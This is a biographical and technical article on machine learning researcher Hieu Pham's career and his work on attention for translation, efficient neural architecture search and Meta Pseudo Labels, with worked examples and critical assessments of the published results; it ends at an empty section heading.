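# Hieu Pham: an AI researcher's career from Carnegie Mellon and Google Brain to xAI, OpenAI and Techcombank

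## Education, career dates and first research on machine translation

Hieu Pham (Phạm Hy Hiếu, born 1992) is a Vietnamese machine learning researcher. He spent his early career at Google Brain, Google's former deep learning group, and later worked at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Since May 2026 he has headed the AI transformation division of Techcombank, a Vietnamese commercial bank. His main papers from the Google years are Efficient Neural Architecture Search, which greatly reduced the computation needed for an algorithm to design a neural network, and Meta Pseudo Labels, which trained image classifiers partly on unlabelled pictures. He is not Hieu H. Pham of VinUniversity in Hanoi, who also publishes on machine learning.

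### Career dates

Pham went to a selective high school attached to Vietnam National University in Ho Chi Minh City and won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2009. In 2011, five American universities offered him full scholarships and he chose Stanford, according to Lecourrier.vn's *De la Silicon Valley à Techcombank* (2026).

The dates from Stanford to Augment, a start-up that makes AI tools for programmers, come from Pham's home page, which still lists Augment as his employer. The later dates come only from press reports. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese AI researcher Pham Hy Hieu leaves OpenAI citing burnout* (2026) covers his arrival at xAI and his departure from OpenAI. Minh Vy (2026), in *Tiến sĩ AI người Việt SN 1992 rời "ông lớn" công nghệ*, took the Techcombank date from the bank's financial report.

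| Dates | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–15 | Stanford University, bachelor's degree in computer science with honours | Pham |
| 2016 | Google Brain (not on his own page) | Lecourrier.vn |
| 2017–21 | Doctorate, Carnegie Mellon University jointly with Google Brain | Pham |
| 2020–23 | Research scientist, Google Brain | Pham |
| 2021–23 | Adjunct post in electrical engineering, National University of Singapore | Minh Vy |
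| March 2023 to 2024 | Augment | Pham; end date from Minh Vy |
| From August 2024 | xAI | Tuoi Tre News |
| Until February 2026 | OpenAI | Tuoi Tre News |
| From 19 May 2026 | Techcombank, head of AI transformation | Minh Vy |

The press accounts do not give the month he moved from xAI to OpenAI. He must have moved after February 2025, when he was still posting about his work on xAI's Grok 3 model.

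Accounts differ on how Pham first came to Google. Bao Lam (2025), in *Working on Elon Musk's 'smartest AI on Earth'*, writes that he left Stanford with offers from Microsoft, Facebook and Google and chose Google, which had rejected him in 2012. Minh Vy writes that Google approached him in 2016 and he accepted the third time it asked, but also that he chose a doctorate over the big companies. Lecourrier.vn includes both, with a job at Google Brain in 2016 followed by the doctorate at 24. That is probably right, though Pham's own page lists nothing between 2015 and 2017.

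Sources also disagree about the year Pham made Forbes Vietnam's "30 Under 30" list. Minh Vy and Lecourrier.vn give 2019, while Chau Anh (2026), in *Vietnamese AI researcher leaves OpenAI due to 'burnout', returns to home country*, gives 2020. His home page does not mention the honour.

Pham was not one of xAI's founders. When the company announced its team on 12 July 2023, its website listed twelve men including Musk, as Fortune (2023) reported, and the full list in Engadget does not include Pham. He had joined Augment four months earlier, and he signed his xAI contract in July 2024. He is easy to confuse with Zihang Dai, who is on the list, was also at Carnegie Mellon and Google Brain, and co-wrote Meta Pseudo Labels with Pham.

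Pham did his doctorate under a programme that Google shared with Carnegie Mellon, which made him both a student at the university's Language Technologies Institute and a Google employee. Minh Vy describes him as the first doctoral student whose fees and computing Google Brain paid for in full. He had a very good first year and then struggled to repeat it. According to Bao Lam, he concluded that complicated, impractical research had little effect and turned to simpler methods, which brought better results in his last years at Google. He defended his thesis in machine learning and computational linguistics in 2021. Bao Lam credits him with six papers at leading conferences and about 5,000 citations.

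### How a network learns to translate

All of this research concerns neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. A network turns its input into numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called weights (or parameters), adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum and passes the output to the next layer. The network's architecture is the set of operations it applies and the way they are connected. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The network makes a prediction on an example that comes with the right answer, a formula called the loss measures how far off the prediction was, and calculus shows which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. This process repeats millions of times on successive batches of examples.

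Pham's first well-known paper was *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015), on translation between English and German. All three authors were at Stanford, and Minh-Thang Luong was the lead author. They started the network with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1 and trained it on 4.5 million pairs of sentences. Their loss was $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the source sentence and $y$ the human translation, so the loss was larger when the network gave the human translation a lower probability. Training took ten to twelve passes through the data, or seven to ten days on a single graphics processor.

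The network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the source sentence word by word and, after each word, holds a list of numbers called a hidden state, which summarizes what it has read so far. The decoder then writes the translation one word at a time. In several earlier systems, the decoder received the source sentence only once, as its starting state, so that state had to hold all the information about even a forty-word sentence.

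Attention removes the bottleneck by giving the decoder access to the hidden states for all the source words. Before writing each new word, the decoder computes how much each source word should count. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had already applied attention to translation. Luong, Pham and Manning simplified their design and compared several forms of attention.

### The scoring formula

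Write $h_t$ for the decoder's hidden state at step $t$ and $\bar{h}_s$ for the encoder's hidden state at source word $s$. The network gives each source word a score and turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one:

$$a_t(s) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{score}(h_t, \bar{h}_s))}{\sum_{s'} \exp(\mathrm{score}(h_t, \bar{h}_{s'}))}$$

(These attention weights are different from the weights that training adjusts. The network computes them afresh for every word it writes.) Luong and colleagues tried three formulas for the score:

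- *dot*: $h_t^\top \bar{h}_s$, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products
- *general*: $h_t^\top W_a \bar{h}_s$, which puts a trained matrix $W_a$ in between, so that the network can learn which entries to compare with which
- *concat*: $v_a^\top \tanh(W_a[h_t; \bar{h}_s])$, which joins the two lists and runs them through a small network of their own, as Bahdanau's system did

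They also had an older version, *location*, which computes the attention weights from the decoder's state alone and never looks at the source words.

As an example, the decoder has the source phrase "the black cat" and is about to write the German noun "Katze". The paper's hidden states have 1,000 numbers per layer, but this example uses two invented numbers for each state: (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "black", (1, 1) for "cat" and (1, 2) for the decoder. The dot scores are then 1, 2 and 3, and their exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. Dividing each exponential by their sum, about 30.2, gives attention weights of 0.09 for "the", 0.24 for "black" and 0.67 for "cat".

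Next the network uses those weights to average the source states into a context vector, $c_t$. In the example, $c_t$ is (0.76, 0.91), which is close to the state for "cat" with some "black" mixed in. The decoder joins $c_t$ to its own state, $h_t$, computes $\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W_c[c_t; h_t])$, and uses the result to assign a probability to each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary.

A further addition, called input feeding, passes $\tilde{h}_t$ to the next step along with the word just written. Without it, the network sets its attention for each word independently, with no direct record of which source words it has already translated.

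### Global and local attention

The procedure above is global attention, since it scores every source word. This takes a lot of computation when the source is a paragraph or a whole document. Local attention scores only the words within $D$ words on either side of a position $p_t$. In the experiments, $D$ was 10.

The simplest way to place the window is to set $p_t = t$, which assumes that the two languages put words in roughly the same order. In the better version, the network predicts the position as $p_t = S \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(v_p^\top \tanh(W_p h_t))$, where $S$ is the length of the source sentence and the sigmoid outputs a value between 0 and 1. A bell curve centred on $p_t$, with standard deviation $D/2$, then reduces the attention weights of words further away.

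Suppose the network predicts position 2.8 in "the black cat" and the window extends one word to either side. "The" falls outside the window, so the attention is split between "black" (0.27) and "cat" (0.73). The bell curve multiplies these weights by 0.28 and 0.92, which gives final weights of 0.07 for "black" and 0.67 for "cat". The weights no longer add up to one, and the formula doesn't rescale them.

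The bell curve makes the weights change smoothly as $p_t$ moves, so ordinary training can adjust the prediction. Hard attention, an earlier method for captioning images, picked a single patch of the picture at a time, and such an all-or-nothing choice needs more complicated training, such as reinforcement learning.

### The English–German results

Luong and colleagues measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. They added one ingredient at a time and tested on 2,737 sentences of news:

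| English-to-German system | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder, no attention | 11.3 |
| + source sentence read backwards | 12.6 |
| + dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network in training) | 14.0 |
| + global attention, *location* score | 16.8 |
| + input feeding | 18.1 |
| Local attention with predicted position, *general* score, instead of global | 19.0 |
| + replacement of unknown words | 20.9 |
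| Eight models combined | 23.0 |

The best earlier neural system, a combination of eight models, had scored 21.6, and the winner of the 2014 competition, which used stored phrases, had scored 20.7. On the 2015 test set, the new combined system scored 25.9, compared with 24.9 for the previous best.

The 5.0-point gain attributed to local attention in the paper's abstract is generous. Most of the rise from 14.0 to 19.0 comes from using attention at all (2.8) and from input feeding (1.3). The last 0.9 comes with the switch to local attention, but that step also replaces the *location* score with the *general* one. In a separate comparison, global attention with the *dot* score reaches 18.6, only 0.4 behind local attention. The experiments are strong evidence for attention, but the paper gives no error margins, so the 0.4 lead is weak evidence for limiting attention to a window. The paper also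 doesn't report separate speeds for the two kinds, although saving computation was the main reason for local attention.

The comparison of scoring formulas is also incomplete. The authors lacked the resources to run every combination. *Dot* did best with global attention and *general* with local, but the paper does not explain why. *Concat* did badly, but the authors had simplified it by fixing part of its matrix and suspected that this was the cause, so the result does not show that Bahdanau's original formula is worse.

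In the other direction, German to English, attention and the other additions raised the system's score from 16.9 to 24.9, well below the 29.2 of a phrase-based system from Edinburgh.

In the sample translations, the network without attention turned "Miranda Kerr" into "Lucas Miranda" and "Roger Dow" into "Roger Cameron", while the attention model got both names right. The plain network also reversed the meaning of "not incompatible" by translating it as "not compatible", whereas the attention model kept the double negative. The attention model's quality also held up as sentences got longer, as one would expect if the single handover had been the problem.

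Pham's honours thesis at Stanford, on the same subject, used neural networks to improve translation between English and German. It won the Ben Wegbreit prize for the best honours thesis of his year, according to Lecourrier.vn. He graduated in 2015. That September, Luong and colleagues published the paper at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, in Lisbon. The thesis and the paper very likely drew on the same research.

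The scoring formula remained in use longer than the system it was part of. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) lists the *general* score as "Luong's version", next to Bahdanau's. The Transformer, the 2017 Google design behind today's large language models, also compares vectors by a dot product, with a scaling factor added. A decade after the original paper, Pham was still working on attention, making it run faster for Grok 3.

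### Quoc Le

Replacing unknown words, which added 1.9 points in the table, was a technique from an earlier paper by Luong and four co-authors. The network had a vocabulary of only the 50,000 most frequent words in each language and wrote a placeholder for any other word. Attention made it possible to trace a placeholder back to a source word and fill in a translation. One of the earlier paper's co-authors, Quoc Le (Lê Viết Quốc), is thanked in the 2015 paper's acknowledgements.

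Le was Pham's main collaborator at Google and co-authored both Efficient Neural Architecture Search and Meta Pseudo Labels. He was born in Huế in 1982, took his doctorate at Stanford and became one of Google's best-known AI researchers. According to Dân trí's *Chuyên gia AI người Việt rời Google để thành lập startup* (2026), he left Google in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. His co-founders are Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat and Oriol Vinyals, all formerly of Google. On 2 December Dean announced that the company had raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round, with Google's parent Alphabet among the investors, according to VnExpress' *Startup AI của 'quái kiệt' Lê Viết Quốc gọi vốn* (2026).

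## Cutting the cost of automated network design

In 2016 Le and Barret Zoph, another Google Brain researcher, built a neural network that designed other neural networks. Engineers usually choose a network's architecture by experience and trial and error. In neural architecture search, an algorithm proposes a candidate, measures how well it performs and uses the score to propose better ones. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le found image classifiers about as good as the best hand-made ones, but the search took an enormous amount of computation. They trained each candidate from random weights for 50 passes through the data, scored it on images held back from training, and then threw the weights away. They did this 12,800 times, training 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs (graphics processors). The whole run took three to four weeks, according to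 the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018).

*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced a method, usually known as ENAS, in which all candidate networks share one set of weights. A new candidate starts with weights that earlier candidates have already trained, so scoring it takes one batch of data instead of hours of training. Pham and Melody Guan, of Stanford, contributed equally to the paper, and their co-authors were Zoph, Le and Jeff Dean. *A Comprehensive Survey of Neural Architecture Search* (2020) credits ENAS as the first architecture search method to propose weight sharing explicitly.

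### One graph, many networks

ENAS starts from a single large graph. Each node is a small calculation, and each arrow carries one node's result to a later node. A candidate is a part of this graph, with some arrows switched on and one operation chosen for each node. In the experiments on text, the candidates were recurrent cells, which are calculations that a network repeats for every word, combining the new word with the cell's previous output.

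Suppose a cell has four nodes and two possible operations, tanh (which squeezes any number to between −1 and 1) and ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero).

- Node 1 always receives the new word and the previous output, so only its operation is open: 2 options.
- Node 2 can only take its input from node 1: 2 options again.
- Node 3 can take its input from node 1 or node 2: 2 × 2 = 4 options.
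- Node 4 can take its input from any of the three earlier nodes: 3 × 2 = 6 options.

That makes 2 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 96 candidates. The formula printed in the paper gives 384 because it includes one input too many for every node after the first, but this error doesn't affect the method. The real cells had twelve nodes and four operations, which gives about 7 × 10¹⁴ candidates, close to the paper's rounded figure of 10¹⁵.

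Each arrow has its own matrix of weights. Write $W_{3,2}$ for the matrix on the arrow from node 2 to node 3. Here are two of the 96 candidates, the first of which is the paper's own example:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | tanh | tanh |
| Node 2 | from node 1 by $W_{2,1}$, ReLU | from node 1 by $W_{2,1}$, tanh |
| Node 3 | from node 2 by $W_{3,2}$, ReLU | from node 1 by $W_{3,1}$, ReLU |
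| Node 4 | from node 1 by $W_{4,1}$, tanh | from node 1 by $W_{4,1}$, tanh |
| Output | average of nodes 3 and 4 | average of nodes 2, 3 and 4 |

The output is the average of all nodes that feed no other node. A and B differ only in the matrix for node 3. They share $W_{2,1}$, $W_{4,1}$ and the two matrices that bring the word and the previous output into node 1, so a training step on A also changes four of the five matrices that B uses. The graph has six possible arrows, each with its own matrix. Together with the two input matrices, that makes eight matrices for all 96 candidates. Training the candidates separately would take 480 matrices.

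The example also shows the weakness of the idea. $W_{2,1}$ is followed by ReLU in A and by tanh in B, so the best values of the matrix for A may be poor for B. Pham and colleagues saw this difficulty, but were encouraged by earlier research in which weights trained for one task had worked well on another.

### The two training steps

A second, smaller network called the controller picks the candidates. It chooses an input for node 2, then an operation for node 2, then an input for node 3 and so on, and each choice influences the next. Training alternates between the shared weights and the controller.

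In the first step, the controller stays fixed. For each batch of training data it samples one candidate, and ordinary training adjusts the shared weights that this candidate uses. This continues for a full pass through the data. The authors expected to need several candidates per batch to get a steady signal, but found that one "works just fine".

In the second step, the shared weights stay fixed while the controller trains, typically for 2,000 rounds. The controller samples a candidate, and the reward is based on how well that candidate performs on a batch of validation data, which is kept separate from the training data. For images, the reward is the candidate's accuracy.

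As with hard attention, a choice between tanh and ReLU is all-or-nothing, so ordinary training can't adjust the controller. ENAS uses a policy gradient rule called REINFORCE, as Zoph and Le had done:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(R_k - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the controller's weights and $J$ for its expected reward. The controller samples $m$ candidates, and candidate $k$, produced by the choices $a_1$ to $a_T$, receives the reward $R_k$. The baseline $b$ is a running average of recent rewards. The rule makes all of a candidate's choices more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

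Suppose the controller gives tanh and ReLU a probability of 0.5 each at node 1 and picks tanh. The candidate scores 0.85 when the running average is 0.80, so $R_k - b$ is 0.05. With a step size of 1 on the logits that set these probabilities, the probability of tanh rises to about 0.512. If the candidate had scored 0.75, it would have dropped to about 0.488. The same $R_k - b$ is used to update every choice in the candidate, including choices that made no difference to the score, so the controller needs thousands of samples to learn which ones matter.

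At the end, the controller samples several candidates, and each is scored on a single validation batch using the shared weights. Only the highest-scoring one is trained from scratch. The shared weights are therefore used to rank candidates and aren't part of the finished network.

Pham had used this learning rule before. In *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Bello, Pham and colleagues trained a network with it to find short round trips through 100 cities. The trips averaged 7.83 in length, against an optimum of 7.77. In *Device Placement Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Mirhoseini, Pham and colleagues used the rule to divide a network's computations among processors, which cut a translation model's training time by 27.8% compared with an expert's arrangement. *Placement Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini,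 2020) later described the same approach for laying out chips.

### Speed and accuracy

Pham and colleagues tested ENAS on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. They used it first to design a whole network, and then, in a separate search, to design small blocks and stack copies of them. Zoph, Le and two colleagues had already stacked blocks this way in NASNet, a successor to the 2016 search that needed less computing power.

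| Search | GPUs and time | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, whole network | 800 for 21–28 days | 4.47% |
| ENAS, whole network | 1 for 0.32 days | 4.23% |
| NASNet, stacked blocks | 450 for 3–4 days | 2.65% |
| ENAS, stacked blocks | 1 for 0.45 days | 2.89% |

Widening the whole networks lowered the errors to 3.65% for Zoph and Le and 3.87% for ENAS. ENAS therefore came close to the searches that used more computing, but didn't clearly beat them. The best hand-designed network in the comparison had an error of 2.56%, but it had 26.2 million weights, compared with 4.6 million for the stacked ENAS network.

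The text experiments used Penn Treebank, a standard dataset for testing how well a model predicts the next word, as measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 60 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. In about ten hours, ENAS found a cell that reached a perplexity of 55.8, compared with 62.4 for Zoph and Le.

"Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing" attributes this improvement entirely to the cell's architecture, which is hard to accept because training techniques had also improved a great deal in the meantime. In the paper's own table, the LSTM, a hand-designed cell from 1997, improves from 68.5 to 57.3 with better techniques and fewer weights, and to 56.0 with a changed output layer. ENAS also used some of the newer techniques, and they probably account for much of its lead over the 2016 search.

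The reduction in computation is far larger than any of these differences, at more than 50,000-fold compared with the 2016 search and 3,000- to 4,000-fold compared with NASNet.

Lecourrier.vn writes that one of Pham's contributions let Google do on one machine in a day what had taken some 400 computers a month. The profile doesn't name the paper, but it is almost certainly the ENAS paper. The numbers look like a blend of two older searches, since NASNet used 450 GPUs for only three or four days, while the search that lasted about a month used 800. The claimed reduction is about 12,000-fold, which lies between the paper's two figures, and ENAS needed less than a day. The profile is more misleading when it describes the work as a saving in *training* models, and Bao Lam likewise credits Pham's research with cutting Google's AI training costs. ENAS reduced the computation needed to choose an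 architecture, but not the computation needed to train the chosen network.

### Is the controller better than chance?

Pham and colleagues checked whether ENAS's search beat picking a candidate at random, but they tried only one random candidate of each kind. The random recurrent cell had a perplexity of 81.2, far worse than the 55.8 for ENAS's cell, and the random image blocks had an error of 6.77%, against 3.54% for ENAS under the same training. They also trained the shared weights without updating the controller, got poor results, and concluded that training the controller was crucial.

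In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019), who like Pham were at Carnegie Mellon, removed the controller. They trained shared weights on randomly chosen candidates, used those weights to score 2,000 more random candidates for the text task, and kept the best. After four such trials, they trained the overall winner in full, and it reached a perplexity of 55.5. On CIFAR-10, the approach averaged 2.85% error, about the same as ENAS.

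Li and Talwalkar also couldn't reproduce the ENAS text result with the released code. They give the published perplexity as 56.3, not 55.8. Training the ENAS cell with another group's code gave 58.6. The ENAS team later released new code with reproduced results, which Li and Talwalkar had not verified.

Their comparison didn't isolate the effect of replacing the controller with random choice, because they drew candidates from the search space of DARTS, a rival method. Chance also affected their results. A second run on the text task ended at 56.5, no better than the 56.4 they got from random search without weight sharing, in which they trained candidates separately and dropped the weak ones early. On images, weight sharing did slightly better, with an average error of 2.92% over six runs against 3.03% without it.

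In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Yu, Sciuto and colleagues ran ENAS ten times and compared the architectures it chose with random ones, training all of them in full. On Penn Treebank the two were indistinguishable, with validation perplexities of 59.9 for ENAS and 60.1 for random cells. On CIFAR-10 ENAS was ahead by 0.35 percentage points, a small but probably real gap. The random cells varied little, so the perplexity of 81.2 that the ENAS paper reported for a random cell looks like the result of a very unlucky draw or poor training, even allowing for differences in set-up.

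One explanation is that people had already excluded most poor designs when they decided which candidates to allow. If nearly every cell in the space is decent, no search can gain much. But Yu and colleagues also found that the search itself was flawed, because shared weights ranked candidates poorly. They trained each of 32 recurrent cells separately ten times to get a true ranking, then compared it with the ranking from shared weights. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was −0.004. For image networks it was 0.195 in the largest space they tried, which means that shared weights put roughly 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

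They then gave the ENAS controller the true accuracies to learn from. In that image space, its chance of beating a random pick rose from 7% to 90%. This suggests that the controller can learn well and that the shared weights were giving it inaccurate scores. Li and Talwalkar's experiments, taken alone, would suggest keeping the shared weights and dropping the controller instead.

Other researchers got better rankings from shared weights. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) reported "decent correlations" with separate training, but found that weight sharing rarely gave a significant advantage over plain random search.

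### Weight sharing today

The original claim that ENAS greatly reduces computation holds up, though the saving is smaller than published. When the DARTS group reran ENAS on images, it found a network with an error of 2.91%, almost exactly the published figure. But the search took four GPU-days, and choosing among the results took two more. Li and Talwalkar suspect that the published search time of half a day leaves out repeated attempts of this kind. Six GPU-days is still 225 to 300 times less than NASNet used. The claim that the trained controller is crucial has held up much less well.

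For some years, the savings in computation were reason enough to use weight sharing. *Automated Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, notes that sharing weights makes rankings less accurate and that no good theory explained when this happens, but says the technique was still popular for its efficiency. By then, there were also scoring methods that needed less computation. *pTNAS* (2024) describes methods that estimate a candidate's quality from a small batch of data before any training.

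Some recent searches again train each candidate separately, but limit the computation by testing far fewer of them. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) uses an AI planner to define the options, tests up to 160 candidates with shortened training, and retrains the best eight in full. *NepScript Genesis* (2026), a small project on handwritten Devanagari digits, trains each candidate for 30 passes through the data, and one of its searches tests only 15 candidates. *PhaseNAS* (2025) replaces the controller with language models. A small model proposes varied architectures, and a larger one refines them once a candidate scores well enough.

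These few examples don't show how common weight sharing still is, but they suggest why it may matter less. Sharing weights was useful when a search had to sift through thousands of candidates, most of them poor. If a language model can propose 160 sensible ones, it is practical to train each one briefly. Short runs can also produce misleading rankings, though. When Li and Talwalkar compared four text cells after 300 of 3,600 training passes, the cell that would finish last was tied for second.

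## Learning from unlabelled images and training at large scale

ENAS saved computing power, but Meta Pseudo Labels, Pham's best-known later result at Google, used an enormous amount of it to train an image classifier on unlabelled pictures. The main test was ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. Researchers compare models by top-1 accuracy, the share of 50,000 test pictures for which a model's top prediction is correct.

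### Pseudo-labels and their weakness

Labelling pictures takes human work, but unlabelled pictures are plentiful. In pseudo-labelling, a network called the teacher trains on labelled pictures, then predicts labels for a much larger unlabelled set. A second network, the student, trains on that set using the predicted labels, called pseudo-labels. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to 300 million unlabelled pictures and reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet. The previous best model had needed 3.5 billion roughly labelled Instagram images and scored 2.0 points lower.

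The weakness is that the teacher stops learning before the student starts. If the teacher misclassifies huskies as wolves, the student trains on thousands of huskies labelled "wolf", and nothing in the procedure corrects the error.

In *Meta Pseudo Labels*, Pham, Xie and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with 2,000 points that form two crescents, one for each class. Only three points in each crescent have labels. A classifier trained on those six points misclassifies some of the points in two corners. Ordinary pseudo-labelling does even worse, because the student learns from the classifier's mistakes. The paper's method finds a better border between the classes from the same six labels.

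### Feedback from the student

In Meta Pseudo Labels, the teacher goes on learning while the student trains. Each round has three steps:

1. The teacher gives an unlabelled picture a probability for each class and draws a pseudo-label at random from those probabilities.
2. The student takes one training step on the picture and its pseudo-label.
3. The updated student classifies a batch of labelled pictures. If its loss on them has fallen, the teacher makes that pseudo-label more likely. If the loss has risen, the teacher makes it less likely.

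Write $\theta_T$ and $\theta_S$ for the weights of the teacher and the student. $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the student's loss on unlabelled pictures, measured against the teacher's pseudo-labels, and $\mathcal{L}_l$ is its loss on labelled pictures. The ideal teacher would solve a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\theta_T}\ \mathcal{L}_l\big(\theta_S^{*}(\theta_T)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta_S^{*}(\theta_T)=\arg\min_{\theta_S}\ \mathcal{L}_u(\theta_T,\theta_S)$$

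In words, the teacher should produce the pseudo-labels that make a fully trained student as good as possible on real labels. Solving this exactly would mean training a new student from start to finish after every change to the teacher. The method instead looks only one step ahead, with $\eta_S$ as the student's step size:

$$\theta_S^{*}(\theta_T)\approx\theta_S' = \theta_S-\eta_S\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}_u(\theta_T,\theta_S)$$

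For a pseudo-label $\hat{y}$ on picture $x$, the teacher then moves against the gradient $h\cdot\nabla_{\theta_T}\big[-\log T(\hat{y}\mid x)\big]$, where $T(\hat{y}\mid x)$ is the probability it gave that label and

$$h=\eta_S\;\nabla\mathcal{L}_l(\theta_S')^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_S}\big[-\log S(\hat{y}\mid x)\big]$$

Here $S(\hat{y}\mid x)$ is the student's probability for the same label. $h$ is positive when the student's step on the pseudo-label points in the same direction as a step that would improve the student on real labels. To a first approximation, $h$ equals the amount by which the student's step reduces its loss on labelled data. This is the policy gradient rule that ENAS used to train its controller, with the pseudo-label as the choice and $h$ as the reward.

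Suppose the teacher sees an unlabelled picture of a cat, gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.4, and draws "dog". After the student trains on that label, its loss on a batch of labelled pictures rises from 0.50 to 0.52, so $h$ is about −0.02. With a step size of 1 on the teacher's logits, the probability of "dog" drops from 0.600 to 0.596. If the teacher had drawn "cat" and the loss had fallen by 0.02, the probability of "cat" would have risen from 0.400 to 0.406. The teacher moves towards the right answer in both cases, but very slowly. Its update also doesn't check whether a particular label was correct, so a wrong label that happens to help the student is rewarded too.

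In practice, the published formula gave values of $h$ from about −50,000 to 50,000, so Pham and colleagues replaced the product of the two gradients with the cosine of the angle between them, which lies between −1 and 1. They call this change crucial for stability. Subtracting a running average from $h$, as in ENAS, helped only slightly.

Feedback alone also trains the teacher too slowly, because the student may have gone badly wrong before the teacher has learned anything useful. The teacher therefore also trains on the labelled pictures and learns to give the same answer for a picture and a distorted copy of it, a technique called unsupervised data augmentation (UDA). The student doesn't train on labelled pictures until a short round of fine-tuning at the end.

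### The ImageNet record

The first version of the paper, from March 2020, reported 86.9% on ImageNet. The record of 90.2% came in the conference version, *Meta Pseudo Labels* by Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021). That version lists Zihang Dai, Qizhe Xie and Quoc Le as Pham's co-authors, and Pham's later citation of the paper adds Minh-Thang Luong. All the results below are for the same architecture, EfficientNet-L2, which has 480 million weights:

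| Training method | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labelled ImageNet pictures only | 85.5% |
| Noisy Student (fixed teacher) | 88.4% |
| Noisy Student with an improved optimiser (previous best) | 88.6% |
| Meta Pseudo Labels | 90.2% |

The unlabelled images came from JFT, a private Google collection of 300 million images, which the Noisy Student team had filtered to 130 million. Training took 11 days on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips. Because the teacher and student models had to be in memory together, Pham and colleagues spread each copy of the pair over 16 cores, splitting every image into 16 strips and every array of weights into 16 parts.

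The method also reached 96.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labelled pictures. With a tenth of ImageNet's labels, a much smaller network, ResNet-50, reached 73.9%. With all of ImageNet's labels and 12.8 million pictures from JFT, ResNet-50 reached 83.2%, compared with 76.9% for ordinary training and 78.9% for Noisy Student.

### Feedback or scale?

The table suggests that adding unlabelled pictures with a fixed teacher brought 2.9 points, and that Meta Pseudo Labels brought another 1.8. Both methods used the same 130 million pictures, so the 1.8 points don't come from more data. Feedback may not explain the whole gain, because the Meta Pseudo Labels run also used slightly larger pictures and a different optimiser for fine-tuning.

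A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix isolates the effect of the feedback better. In this lighter version, the large teacher stays fixed, and only a small five-layer network, which adjusts the teacher's probabilities, learns from the student. According to the paper, this adjustment is the only difference from Noisy Student. On ImageNet, with extra pictures from a public Flickr collection, accuracy was 84.49% with labelled pictures only, 85.81% with Noisy Student and 86.87% with feedback. The extra pictures therefore added 1.32 points and the feedback another 1.06, though each accuracy figure comes from a single run. On CIFAR-10, the feedback added 0.34 points over five runs, well beyond the variation between runs. On a set of house-number photographs, it made no clear difference.

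Accuracy was also higher with feedback in the other ablations, by varying amounts. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, adding Meta Pseudo Labels to three differently trained teachers brought gains of 0.3, 0.6 and 2.0 points. When the team used no extra images and had the teacher relabel the 4,000 labelled ones, accuracy still rose from 82.1% to 83.7%. The largest reported gain was 5.25 points over UDA, with a tenth of ImageNet's labels. But that comparison was between a student with an adaptive teacher and a single network with no teacher, so it doesn't show what a fixed UDA teacher would have achieved. The benefit levelled off as the number of labels grew.

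Feedback therefore probably adds one to two points on full ImageNet, less than the unlabelled pictures add. That gain may not all reflect better vision. Meta Pseudo Labels leads Noisy Student by 1.8 points on ImageNet, but by only about 0.5 on ImageNet-ReaL, which has the same test pictures with corrected labels. On ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in paintings, cartoons and origami, it scored 72.7% and Noisy Student 74.9%, according to a later paper by Pham. Since the feedback rewards agreement with ImageNet's labels, the student may partly have learned the quirks of that collection.

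The memory needed for two networks remained a drawback, so *Self Meta Pseudo Labels* (2022) drops the separate teacher. A single network labels the unlabelled pictures, discards the labels it is less confident in, trains on the rest, and then makes a second update that depends on how well the first one worked.

In 2021, the year the conference version of Meta Pseudo Labels appeared, two Google teams broke its record. One reached 90.45% with a large Vision Transformer, and the other, which included Dai and Le, reached 90.88% with an architecture called CoAtNet. The best result rose to 91.0% in 2022 and 91.1% in 2023, less than a point above that of Meta Pseudo Labels. By then Pham and others were trying to classify ImageNet's pictures without using its labels.

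### Learning from captions

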